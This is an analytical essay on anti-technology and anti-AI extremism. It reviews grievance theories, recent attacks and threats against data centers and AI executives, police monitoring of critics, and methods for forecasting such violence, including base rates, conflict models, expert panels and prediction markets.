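Researchers use the term "anti-technology extremism" for ideologies that justify violence against technology and those who build it. Mauro Lubrano, whose *Stop the Machines* (2025) was the first academic book on the subject, divides the grievances behind it into three kinds:

- Material grievances concern lost work, exploitation and inequality.
- Ontological grievances concern what technology does to people's identity, freedom and sense of meaning.
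- Existential grievances arise from the belief that technology threatens humanity, nature or civilisation itself.

The Luddites' and Swing rioters' grievances were mostly material, although skilled knitters also lost some pride when they saw beginners making poor stockings. Kaczynski's grievances were mostly ontological, since he believed that industrial life destroyed human freedom. The ELF's were closer to existential. Fear of illness from a phone mast doesn't fit clearly into any of these three categories.

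Material grievances are much easier to settle than the other two. An employer can raise pay and a government can compensate people for lost work, but neither can partly satisfy someone who thinks that machines are destroying human freedom. Lipset and Rokkan drew the same distinction between conflicts over wages and conflicts over human destiny.

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) finds that anti-technology extremists attack researchers and executives partly to set an example for others to follow. They attack power lines, railways and data centers because the technological system depends on them. Insurrectionary anarchists, who see technology as a tool of state control, have carried out many of these attacks. Eco-extremists attack civilisation in the name of wild nature, and eco-fascists combine concern for nature with racism. One eco-extremist network, Individualists Tending Towards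 the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and claimed 48 attacks in all before its activity declined. Kaczynski, its early inspiration, had disowned it by 2012.

Lubrano distinguishes all these people from ordinary critics of technology and from radicals who want to dismantle the technological system peacefully. Forecasters need the same distinction, because a person who believes that AI will end civilisation can respond by writing to a legislator.

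### What might be different about AI

Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances about AI to spread well beyond anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. He sorts them into three areas: the economy, including lost jobs and the costs of data centers; the power of the state, including surveillance, automated weapons and a failure to regulate; and personal life, including loneliness and the harm chatbots may cause vulnerable users. He also gives two reasons why AI could make such grievances more dangerous than those over earlier technologies.

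He calls the first the "accountability gap". AI can contribute to serious harm without anyone clearly deciding to cause it. Suppose software rejects a disabled man's claim for benefits. The engineers who designed it months earlier had never heard of him, the agency that bought it did not examine his case, and the clerk who sends the letter cannot change the result. Since he can't find anyone who made the decision, he may direct his anger at a visible target, such as a famous chief executive, a local councillor who approved a data center, or the data center itself. If executives hire guards, attackers may choose less protected people.

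This argument is in tension with the theory it extends. If violence needs somebody to blame, harm with no clear culprit should produce less of it. Veilleux-Lepage replies that people find a substitute, but then the theory predicts violence whether or not there is an obvious culprit. People may also blame something other than the technology, as voters who lost work to industrial robots often did when they blamed immigrants and trade. A job applicant who can't tell why an employer rejected them may blame nobody. Researchers could test the accountability gap by asking whether people harmed by an automated system are more willing to accept violence than people harmed in the same way by a named official. Veilleux-Lepage relies instead on historical analogies and a few early cases, and says the framework does not predict when or how often attacks will happen.

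The second argument, the "tempo problem", is that when a technology spreads quickly, legitimate ways to get help seem closed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in November 2022, while legislatures, courts and retraining programmes usually need years to respond to a new technology. In the meantime, people who have lost something may reasonably conclude that nobody will help them.

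The historical record only partly supports the idea that fast technological change leads to violence. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, farmers began to adopt it faster after 1810, and the great riots came in 1830. Parliament had at least twenty years to act but did little for the labourers. Even a slow change can therefore lead to violence if institutions ignore it. A fast change may not if they respond, and American voters restricted data centers in dozens of places within a few years of the AI boom. But they have had no comparable vote on whether companies may build superintelligence, so the risk that technology will outpace institutions looks more serious there.

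Timing is especially important when people fear extinction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within two years may think that even a well-designed law would come too late, whereas a worker who has lost a job can still hope for compensation next year. De Garis gave his Terrans this motive for striking first. Veilleux-Lepage treats fear of extinction as a separate kind of grievance because the harm lies entirely in the future, and warns that it could motivate a disillusioned AI researcher with inside access. This is still speculation, as he knows of no AI researcher who has planned or committed political violence.

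### Why grievance predicts so little

The most serious objection to all these explanations is that far more people have grievances than commit violence. The 64% of American adults who think AI is developing too quickly amount to about 170 million people. Suppose 17 of them, or one in ten million, each committed an attack over AI in a year. If that share then rose to 80% and the risk per person stayed the same, the expected number of attacks would rise to about 21, a difference that chance could easily produce. A poll showing more alarm about AI is therefore almost no help in predicting whether there will be more attacks next year.

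Even in the Swing riots, which involved an unusually large part of the population, nearly three-quarters of parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. About nine in ten parishes with riots had no recorded machine, though many probably had one that was never advertised in a newspaper.

Veilleux-Lepage accepts that grievances are not enough to cause violence. He presents them as preconditions that allow other processes to push a few people towards an attack. Voth made a similar point to the American Economic Association by comparing the Swing riots to a wildfire. Somebody will always throw a match, he argued, so it is more useful to ask why the forest was dry.

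This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting. A precondition helps a forecaster only if it is present in some places and absent in others, as threshing machines were, and dissatisfaction with AI is present nearly everywhere. Veilleux-Lepage says that the framework is useful in practice for showing where grievances are most concentrated and whom people might attack, which is a more modest aim than predicting how many people will attack. If an imaginary grievance counts, as it did for the 5G attackers, then the claim that grievance is necessary means little more than that attackers have a motive.

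The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko help to explain why grievance doesn't always lead to violence by treating radical opinions and radical acts as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for the cause is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. Someone can believe for a whole lifetime that violence is justified and still do nothing for the cause.

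Many people can approve of violence while very few commit it. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. About a week later, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. That share represents millions of people, but almost none of them went on to attack anyone. Their approval still matters because it may encourage someone who is already close to acting.

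People can also take part in violence without first holding radical opinions. In *Friction*, McCauley and Moskalenko describe people who followed a friend or lover into a violent group, wanted excitement or status, or had lost the job and relationships that kept their life stable. A survey about technology would not measure any of these, so two people with the same views on AI could differ in how likely they are to take part in violence.

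### Organised campaigns and lone attackers

An organised campaign is partly predictable because it needs recruits, secrecy and usually the goodwill of people nearby. Before a campaign like the Luddites', one would expect an identifiable group suffering heavy losses, failed negotiations or petitions, and neighbours who refused to help the police. The Luddites had leaders and demands, so employers could reduce the violence by agreeing to better terms. Some hosiers did, and a published list of thanks from the workmen implied that these hosiers' frames would now be safe.

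A lone attacker needs none of this. Kaczynski had no followers who could accept a deal, so nobody could have negotiated an end to his bombings on behalf of the people he claimed to speak for. A concession that satisfies 99% of a movement may not affect the one member who has given up on the movement. The number of lone attacks depends heavily on chance and imitation. An attacker's influence can also last long after the attacks end. According to HSToday, Kaczynski gained most of his influence among anarchists after 2011, some fifteen years after his arrest, and the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik copied passages from his manifesto.

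The Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front were between the two. Their members shared a cause and a name, but small groups chose their own targets. A network like this is hard to negotiate with because no leader can order everyone to stop. It is easier to break up than a mass movement, though, because anyone arrested can inform on the others. Lubrano thinks that recent anti-technology violence mostly follows this pattern or comes from lone attackers. He sees attackers in different countries choosing similar targets, but with little coordination.

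Job losses and closed political channels should matter most in forecasts of organised violence. AI has not yet caused poverty as sudden and concentrated as that of the English farm labourers who lost their winter work before the Swing riots. If it did, and the people affected could neither find other work nor get help from the government, the riots would become a much closer comparison. Forecasts of lone attacks have to start from counts of past incidents, and those counts are poor. Lubrano reports that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, because researchers have recorded many such attacks simply as left-wing, anarchist, environmentalist or right-wing.

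## How much anti-AI violence has there been?

Two attacks in April 2026 made anti-AI violence national news in the United States. On 6 April, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis. Four days later, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Neither attack injured anyone. Saboteurs in Europe had already been burning power cables and construction sites, partly in protest against AI, but their attacks received much less publicity.

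### The shots in Indianapolis

The councillor, Ron Gibson, had supported a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. A city commission approved the project on 1 April, according to Good Morning America. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son after midnight, and that the attacker left a note on the doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

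Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, according to Mirror Indy (2026), and the FBI joined the investigation. ACLED, which collects data on conflict worldwide, still described the attacker as unidentified in its May *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), and no later arrest is known. The note is good evidence of a motive, but without a suspect nobody can tell whether the attacker lived nearby, had help or had some other quarrel with Gibson.

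Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers was widespread in the county, but that the shooting was the first time it had turned violent. Gibson continued to support the data center.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house early on 10 April, setting fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

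Federal prosecutors have charged a Texas man with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes firebombs (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California has charged him separately with attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026).

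The lawyers disagree most openly about the defendant's state of mind. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said he wanted to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, and cited documents in which he expressed hatred of the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he had acute psychosis. Courthouse News reported that Ward told the court the defendant had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Both accounts could be true, because someone with psychosis can still choose a target for political reasons. But if illness was the main cause, the attack is weaker evidence that more people who fear AI will turn violent.

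ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on 8 July. Moreno-Gama's diagnosis made him eligible for a programme that offers treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not pursuing it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No verdict is known in either the state or the federal case, so the allegations remain unproved.

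Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police also wanted to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### Threats and an alleged plot

Many more people have threatened violence than have committed it. The Soufan Center, a research group that studies political violence, collected posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports hundreds of posts with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats, but these were a small fraction of the posts opposing data centers. Most direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure. Only a small minority of the posts threatened council members, planning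 commissions or construction companies.

The hundreds of posts may represent far fewer dangerous people, because one person can write dozens and many of the posts were images of fire or guillotines with no specific target. The search could also have missed a lot, because some users disguise words such as "arson" with misspellings and emojis, and it did not cover phone calls or letters.

A threat can have serious effects even if nobody carries it out. In May 2026, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a company was building a disputed data center, announced her resignation, citing death threats. By contrast, Gibson stayed in office after the shooting in Indianapolis.

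In June, the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill senior officials at a UFC martial arts event at the White House. The Soufan Center lists water use by data centers as one of a range of grievances behind the plot, so calling it anti-AI would exaggerate AI's role.

### Sabotage in Europe

European attackers have mostly damaged property. Lubrano, writing for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), describes several recent cases. In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, near Paris. The cell accused the owner, Equinix, of helping companies that develop AI for surveillance and for weapons used in Gaza. In January 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, claimed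 responsibility and said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and power-hungry AI data centers.

On 7 April, between the two American attacks, incendiary devices damaged a technology centre under construction in Pisa and electrical facilities near Bourges in central France. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war. The facilities near Bourges supplied arms factories, so that attack might have happened even without modern AI. A few days earlier, police in Rome had arrested a 26-year-old who rejected modern technological society as a whole. He allegedly planned attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski and ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

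Some incidents are at the edge of what most people would call violence. In July, activists from Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. They objected to its electricity use and to the undemocratic power of a few very rich people.

### Ten incidents, or two

The table lists the main incidents from November 2025 to July 2026. It is certainly incomplete, especially for threats and minor sabotage.

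| Date | Incident | Type | Link to AI | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fire at a data center site, Meudon | Property damage | Stated, along with surveillance and Gaza | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| January 2026 | Fire on power cables, Berlin | Property damage | Stated, along with fossil fuels | The Vulkangruppe claimed it |
| 3 April | Arrest in Rome | Alleged preparation | Part of a wider hatred of technology | Allegation only |
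| 6 April | Shots at Ron Gibson's home | Attack on an occupied home | Note about data centers | No known suspect |
| 7 April | Incendiary devices, Pisa | Property damage | Unclear | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| 7 April | Incendiary devices, near Bourges | Property damage | Unclear | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| 10 April | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home | Attack on a home | Alleged hatred of AI | Not guilty plea, motive disputed |
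| May | Death threats, Saline Township | Threat | Disputed data center | The treasurer's own account |
| June | Plot against a White House event | Alleged plot | One grievance among several | Allegation only |
| July | Chemical balloons at a Microsoft site | Attack on property | Data center as target | Extinction Rebellion took part |

This list contains ten incidents. Excluding threats and plots leaves seven, five of which had AI or a data center as a stated target or grievance. Only two were attacks on people's homes, and neither has led to a known conviction. People could therefore use accurate numbers either to argue that there is a wave of anti-AI terrorism or to dismiss the idea.

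Lubrano's category, anti-technology extremism, is wider still. It includes the sabotage of French railways during the 2024 Olympics, which affected about 800,000 passengers, and an arson attack on the power supply during the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, which affected about 160,000 homes. It also includes anarchist attacks on Tesla dealerships in several European cities in spring 2025. Those attacks coincided with mass protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government, and Lubrano admits that the two were not clearly separate. The category is useful for studying a long tradition of sabotage, but counting everything in it as anti-AI violence would greatly overstate the amount.

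The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) on 22 October. The paper compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. McCabe treats AI as a possible new cause, whereas Lubrano sees the recent attacks as the continuation of an old one. Lubrano's approach suggests that low-level sabotage will continue at about its past rate. If AI is a new cause, forecasters have no past rate to start from, and the violence could fade or grow quickly.

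Lubrano (2026) argues in *A Silent Escalation*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), that anti-technology violence has been rising for years and that most people noticed only when someone attacked a famous executive. Lubrano also wrote the ICCT article that makes this argument, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

Lubrano's point about publicity is convincing, but it also weakens his claim of escalation. Suppose ten attacks happen every year, and journalists report two of them as anti-technology violence before the Altman case and six afterwards. The recorded total would triple even though the number of attacks had stayed the same. Classification causes similar problems. Databases have often listed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist, and recoding old cases would reveal more anti-technology attacks in the past, which could make the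 recent increase look smaller. Lubrano describes many attacks but has no complete count by year, so the escalation is plausible but unproved.

Europol's figures do not measure anti-AI violence specifically. According to Lubrano, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, including failed and foiled attacks. Some of these had nothing to do with technology, and their share can rise because other kinds of attack become rarer.

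### How this compares with other political violence

Anti-AI violence is a very small part of American political violence. The Week's *Political violence* describes a CSIS dataset of 750 domestic terrorist attacks and plots from 1994 to the summer of 2025, or about 24 a year. If both April attacks met the definition of terrorism, they would equal about 8% of an average year's total. In the ten years to mid-2025, right-wing extremists killed 112 people in the United States and left-wing extremists killed 13. None of the American incidents in the table killed anyone.

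Small numbers in the same dataset can easily mislead. Byman and McCabe (2025), in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, used it to report that left-wing attacks were outnumbering far-right ones for the first time in more than 30 years, though they stressed that left-wing attacks had risen from very low levels. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, objected that the analysis had fatal flaws and could feed false narratives about political violence. Two attacks in one week cannot establish a trend in anti-AI violence, given that even part of a year may be too little data to compare two large movements.

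Officials are also attacked for reasons other than AI. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) found that, among attackers and plotters who wanted to harm a specific group or target, 33% mainly targeted police and other first responders, and 21% mainly targeted public officials or public figures. In June 2025, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband in their home. The shooting at Gibson's house could have been part of that wider pattern as much as a reaction to AI.

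### Do bodyguards put local officials at risk?

*Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), which proposed the "accountability gap", also suggests that better protection for technology executives will push attackers towards easier targets. A councillor who approves a data center has no bodyguard, lives nearby and has made an identifiable decision about a technology that otherwise seems remote. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* applies the same reasoning to data centers. If one has strong fences and guards, an attacker may choose the substation or power line that supplies it.

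The April attacks do not support the idea that attackers switch to softer targets, though the idea is reasonable. The shots at Gibson's home came four days before the firebomb at Altman's, so the Altman attack cannot have led the gunman to choose a softer target. The apparent motives also differed. Somebody who wants to stop a data center in Martindale-Brightwood has an obvious reason to threaten the local councillor, regardless of Altman's security. Moreno-Gama allegedly feared human extinction, so an Indianapolis councillor would have been an unlikely substitute for the head of OpenAI.

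The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) says the center's monitoring already bears out the prediction, because some of the most threatening language concerns local decisions about data centers. This shows that officials receive threats, but not that those threats would otherwise have gone to executives. A simpler explanation is that more officials now have to vote on data centers. The Soufan Center cites a research firm's finding that hundreds of local groups were opposing data centers in 42 states by the end of 2025. The center also found in July that most direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure, which fits poorly with a general shift towards officials.

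The Miami Herald has nonetheless presented the claim as an established fact, reporting that the West Point journal's study had "found" that grievances were shifting from executives to local officials. Veilleux-Lepage says the study does not test hypotheses. To test this one, researchers would need to record threats against both groups before and after companies improved their security. If better security were causing the shift, threats against officials should rise even where the number of disputed projects stayed the same.

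Local governments have good reason to protect their members whatever the cause. If the danger to councillors comes mainly from the number of disputed projects, fairer planning procedures might reduce it. But if attackers are turning to councillors because other targets have bodyguards, that shift would continue until councillors had protection too.

### Condemnation, and the argument over blame

Opponents of AI and data centres condemned the attacks. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighbourhood group fighting the project that Gibson supported, said, "We will not allow violence to define this movement." Moreno-Gama had once joined a group that wants to pause AI development and posted regularly on its Discord server. That group and many others distanced themselves from him. The Soufan Center found some messages of support for him online, though far fewer than for Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors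 accuse of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

In late 2025 the activist group StopAI expelled a co-founder. Another of its leaders said the co-founder had punched him in an argument about the organisation. When the co-founder disappeared, StopAI warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed, so the incident does not count as violence against an AI company. It still shows why police might want campaigners to trust them, since members of a group are often the first to notice that someone is in trouble.

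The Altman case strengthens the argument that alarming rhetoric about AI encourages violence. Moreno-Gama reportedly wrote that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction, and the Soufan Center says his online posts moved from an interest in AI safety to support for martyrdom. However, Altman signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so if such warnings are to blame for the attack, the industry's leaders share that blame. Millions of people have also heard these warnings without attacking anyone.

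A warning about AI is different from a call to kill the people who build it. In a podcast interview months before the attack, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives. Campaigners can reasonably refuse to tolerate statements like that and still warn that AI is dangerous.

### When police watch the critics

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a possible source of terrorism. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes unpublished documents from federal, state and local agencies, which run to more than 1,000 pages according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. They include reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and "fusion centers", where agencies at all three levels share intelligence. A New York intelligence bureau warned that disruption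 from AI in the next five years might bring huge protests that could turn into riots and attacks by extremists who oppose technology. WIRED notes that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" groups together a wide range of ideologies and does not appear in any public guide to domestic extremism from Homeland Security or the FBI.

The Intercept obtained a similar report from a fusion center in Philadelphia and argues that counterterrorism officials are putting data center sceptics "under a microscope". Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* fear surveillance and the criminalization of peaceful opposition.

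Veilleux-Lepage and the Counter Extremism Project both warn that such treatment could also cause the violence it is supposed to prevent, by making peaceful channels seem closed. A resident who learns that police have a file on a planning meeting may stop attending. Most such people would give up, but a few might conclude that lawful protest is pointless. Members of campaign groups would also have less reason to do as StopAI did and report someone they were worried about.

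This objection rests on theory and historical comparison rather than on a measured effect among critics of AI. Police work can stop political violence, as the arrests of Earth Liberation Front members did, but that investigation pursued people who had committed arson. Monitoring a whole movement is inefficient. If a million people criticised data centers online and ten of them were planning an attack, a screening system that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

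The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and steps towards one. That standard would justify investigating a list of executives' home addresses but not a sign in a front garden. The project also wants data center operators, utilities and local police to share information. Unless they share only information about specific threats, a developer could use the arrangement to give the police the names of its lawful opponents.

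Lubrano notes that the US government's new counterterrorism strategy makes fighting far-left terrorism a top priority. Anarchists have carried out much of the European sabotage, but Lubrano sees no link between either of the April attacks in the United States and a particular ideology or network. Police who looked for anti-AI violence mainly among left-wing groups would probably have missed both attacks.

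## How can the chances be estimated?

Forecasters can estimate the chances of political conflict over AI in four main ways: count how earlier controversies turned out, use a statistical model of armed conflict, survey experts, or check prediction markets. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each method suits the four outcomes.

| Method | Gap in opinion | Party sorting | Cleavage | Political violence |
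|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Little use, since polls measure it directly | Rough guide | Rough guide | Useful for attacks, poor for rare deaths |
| Conflict models | None | None | None | Civil war only |
| Expert panels | Good | Good | Possible, but slow to check | Possible |
| Prediction markets | Good | Good | Poor | Good for events with a deadline |

### Base rates from earlier controversies

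Three of the eight earlier cases, which range from nuclear power to nanotechnology, combined concentrated costs, opposing parties and lasting organisations. This gives a base rate of 38% for something like a cleavage. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 69%, and even that range assumes the cases were independent.

The estimate depends more on the choice of cases than on the arithmetic. Counting only the four American cases, one of which qualifies, lowers the rate to 25%. Keeping all eight cases and adding eight technologies that caused no lasting dispute would make it 19%.

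Kahan and Rejeski also relied on comparisons like these when they warned of a conflict over nanotechnology that never happened. Base rates are more useful for forecasting attacks, because there are more past attacks to count.

### Statistical models of armed conflict

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues presented one of the best-known models of political instability in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They identified 141 episodes of instability around the world between 1955 and 2003. An episode could be a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, the sudden collapse of a democracy or a central government, or the mass killing of an ethnic or political group. They matched 117 of these with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years, then looked for conditions that distinguished the two groups two years before the instability began.

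Four conditions were enough to classify just over 80% of cases correctly: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Partial democracies in which rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all were most at risk. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of full autocracies.

A model with 80% accuracy can still give mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Instability began in only 1.9% of the country-years (one country observed for one year) that Goldstone and colleagues studied. In 1,000 country-years, the model would correctly predict about 15 of 19 outbreaks but also raise about 180 false alarms, so only one warning in thirteen would be right. A stricter threshold for issuing warnings would reduce the false alarms but miss more outbreaks.

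The model's predictive power also declined. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that it peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period the original study had used to test the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

ViEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, makes more detailed forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) asked 13 research teams to predict how many people would die each month in armed conflicts involving a state. The teams could make predictions for whole countries or, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres wide. In an earlier competition, most models did worse on common measures than a simple forecast of no change. Even sophisticated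 models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

For the new competition, Hegre and colleagues asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. An average can hide the most important danger, a small chance of many deaths. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

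Data on past violence seem to provide most of these models' predictive power. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only conflict history and nearly matches ViEWS's best combination of models over 36 months. Another such model, in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), outperforms the 2020 version of ViEWS, which also used economic and political data. Models like these have nothing to extrapolate from in a country with no history of violence over AI.

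These models are therefore of little use for forecasting conflict over AI. A firebomb attack on an executive's home falls far below Goldstone and colleagues' threshold of 1,000 deaths, and it would not qualify as a conflict involving a state in ViEWS. The models are relevant only to a war like the one de Garis predicted, and even that risk would affect their forecasts only if it changed conditions such as the type of regime.

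### Expert panels

A panel can forecast any of the four outcomes if the question is precise. *Introducing LEAP*, about a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, drew a correction over how one result was reported. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a forecaster could think rapid progress 90% likely and still expect most of the panel to describe it differently.

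Experts on a technology can also misjudge its politics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, more than three times the actual 0.625%. They overestimated public concern even though they underestimated the industry's growth. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

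AI systems now offer a cheaper alternative to a panel. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. They still have trouble with conditional questions, such as how much a Democratic victory in 2028 would change the chance of a federal moratorium on data centers. Many of the important questions about conflict over AI take this form, and nobody can fully check the answers, because only one of the alternatives will happen.

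### Prediction markets and what they currently show

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price serves as the estimated chance. Metaculus combines forecasts that its users submit, without betting. Both sites are better for questions about polls, protests and attacks than for questions about a political cleavage, because users would have to wait a decade or more and then agree on whether one existed.

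Both sites also hosted the question about technology as the country's most important problem in 2025. The estimate on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%, which was too high but closer than the panel's. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* had only three traders, and its prices implied a 51% chance of a result above 1%.

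Four current forecasts bear directly on conflict over AI. All of them predate the November 2026 elections, and the oldest is from December 2025.

**A top election issue in 2028.** In spring 2026, Manifold's market *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* gave a 73% chance, with 56 traders. It resolves "yes" if AI or a related harm, such as job losses or autonomous weapons, ranks in the top five in Gallup's polls before the election. Issues are ranked by the share of respondents who call them extremely or very important. The market's probability had been 64% when it had 52 traders, and 51% in September 2024, when it had 27.

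The rule does not cover what happens if Gallup leaves AI off its list, or whether a general item about jobs would count. The standard is also high, because people call most issues important. In a midterm poll (Gallup, 2018), 11 of 12 issues each received one of the top two ratings from a majority of voters. In Gallup (2024), the economy scored 90%, democracy 85%, and terrorism and national security 83%. AI would probably need about 80% to reach the top five. Just over half of voters told exit pollsters in 2026 that data centers were a major factor in their vote. The question was different, but the result suggests that 73% is too high.

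In July 2026, 96 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that 11.7% of Americans would consider AI or the advancement of computers and technology the most important problem in January 2028. In 2025 the estimate was 19.3%, from 136 forecasters. Metaculus plans to settle the question on 1 February 2028.

Technology would have to overtake immigration within about sixteen months to rise that far from the 1% it scored in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* in September 2026. Some Metaculus users argued for a lower figure, partly because even the biggest issues score modestly although respondents can name several. If forecasters were overestimating public concern by as much as the 2025 panel did, the result would be about 4%.

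Manifold's *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* showed a 20% chance in December 2025. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The question resolves "yes" only if credible sources confirm that at least 100,000 people were physically present at an organised protest, anywhere in the world, whose primary aim was to oppose AGI's development or use. A huge march against layoffs or data centers might not count. The estimate is little more than a few people's guess, because only ten people had traded and their bets totalled about 250 units of play money, a quarter of what the site offers a new user.

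Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* showed an 89% chance in April 2026, with 21 traders. Its creator changed the rule several times. To count, an attack must be physical, be intended to oppose AI development, and have a realistic chance of seriously damaging the data center's capabilities. Minor vandalism, ordinary cyberattacks and shots fired at a building don't count. The creator decided that the attacks on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's offices were not serious enough.

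The traders then argued over an American and Israeli air strike in April that damaged a university computing centre in Tehran. One bet 1,000 units that it counted, in a market with about 3,000 units of total trading. Others replied that the strike was an act of war and had nothing to do with stopping AI. The arsonists at Meudon had a clearer motive, but a data centre under construction arguably has no capabilities to damage. The 89% therefore depends partly on how one person will interpret the rule, and it is not an estimate of the chance that AI's opponents will destroy a working data centre.

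### A worked example: attacks

This example is illustrative. Suppose that attacks are a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of a year with no attacks is then e^(−λ). The forecaster doesn't know λ, so they start with a range of possible values, called a prior, and update it with the record so far. Gamma(0.5, 0) is a common prior for someone who knows very little. After *k* events in *T* years, it becomes Gamma(*k* + 0.5, *T*), and averaging e^(−λ) over that distribution gives

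chance of no events next year = (*T* / (*T* + 1))^(*k* + 0.5)

| Record so far | Chance of none next year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three attacks in one year | (1/2)^3.5 = 9% | 91% |
| No fatal attacks in one year | (1/2)^0.5 = 71% | 29% |
| No fatal attacks in three years | (3/4)^0.5 = 87% | 13% |

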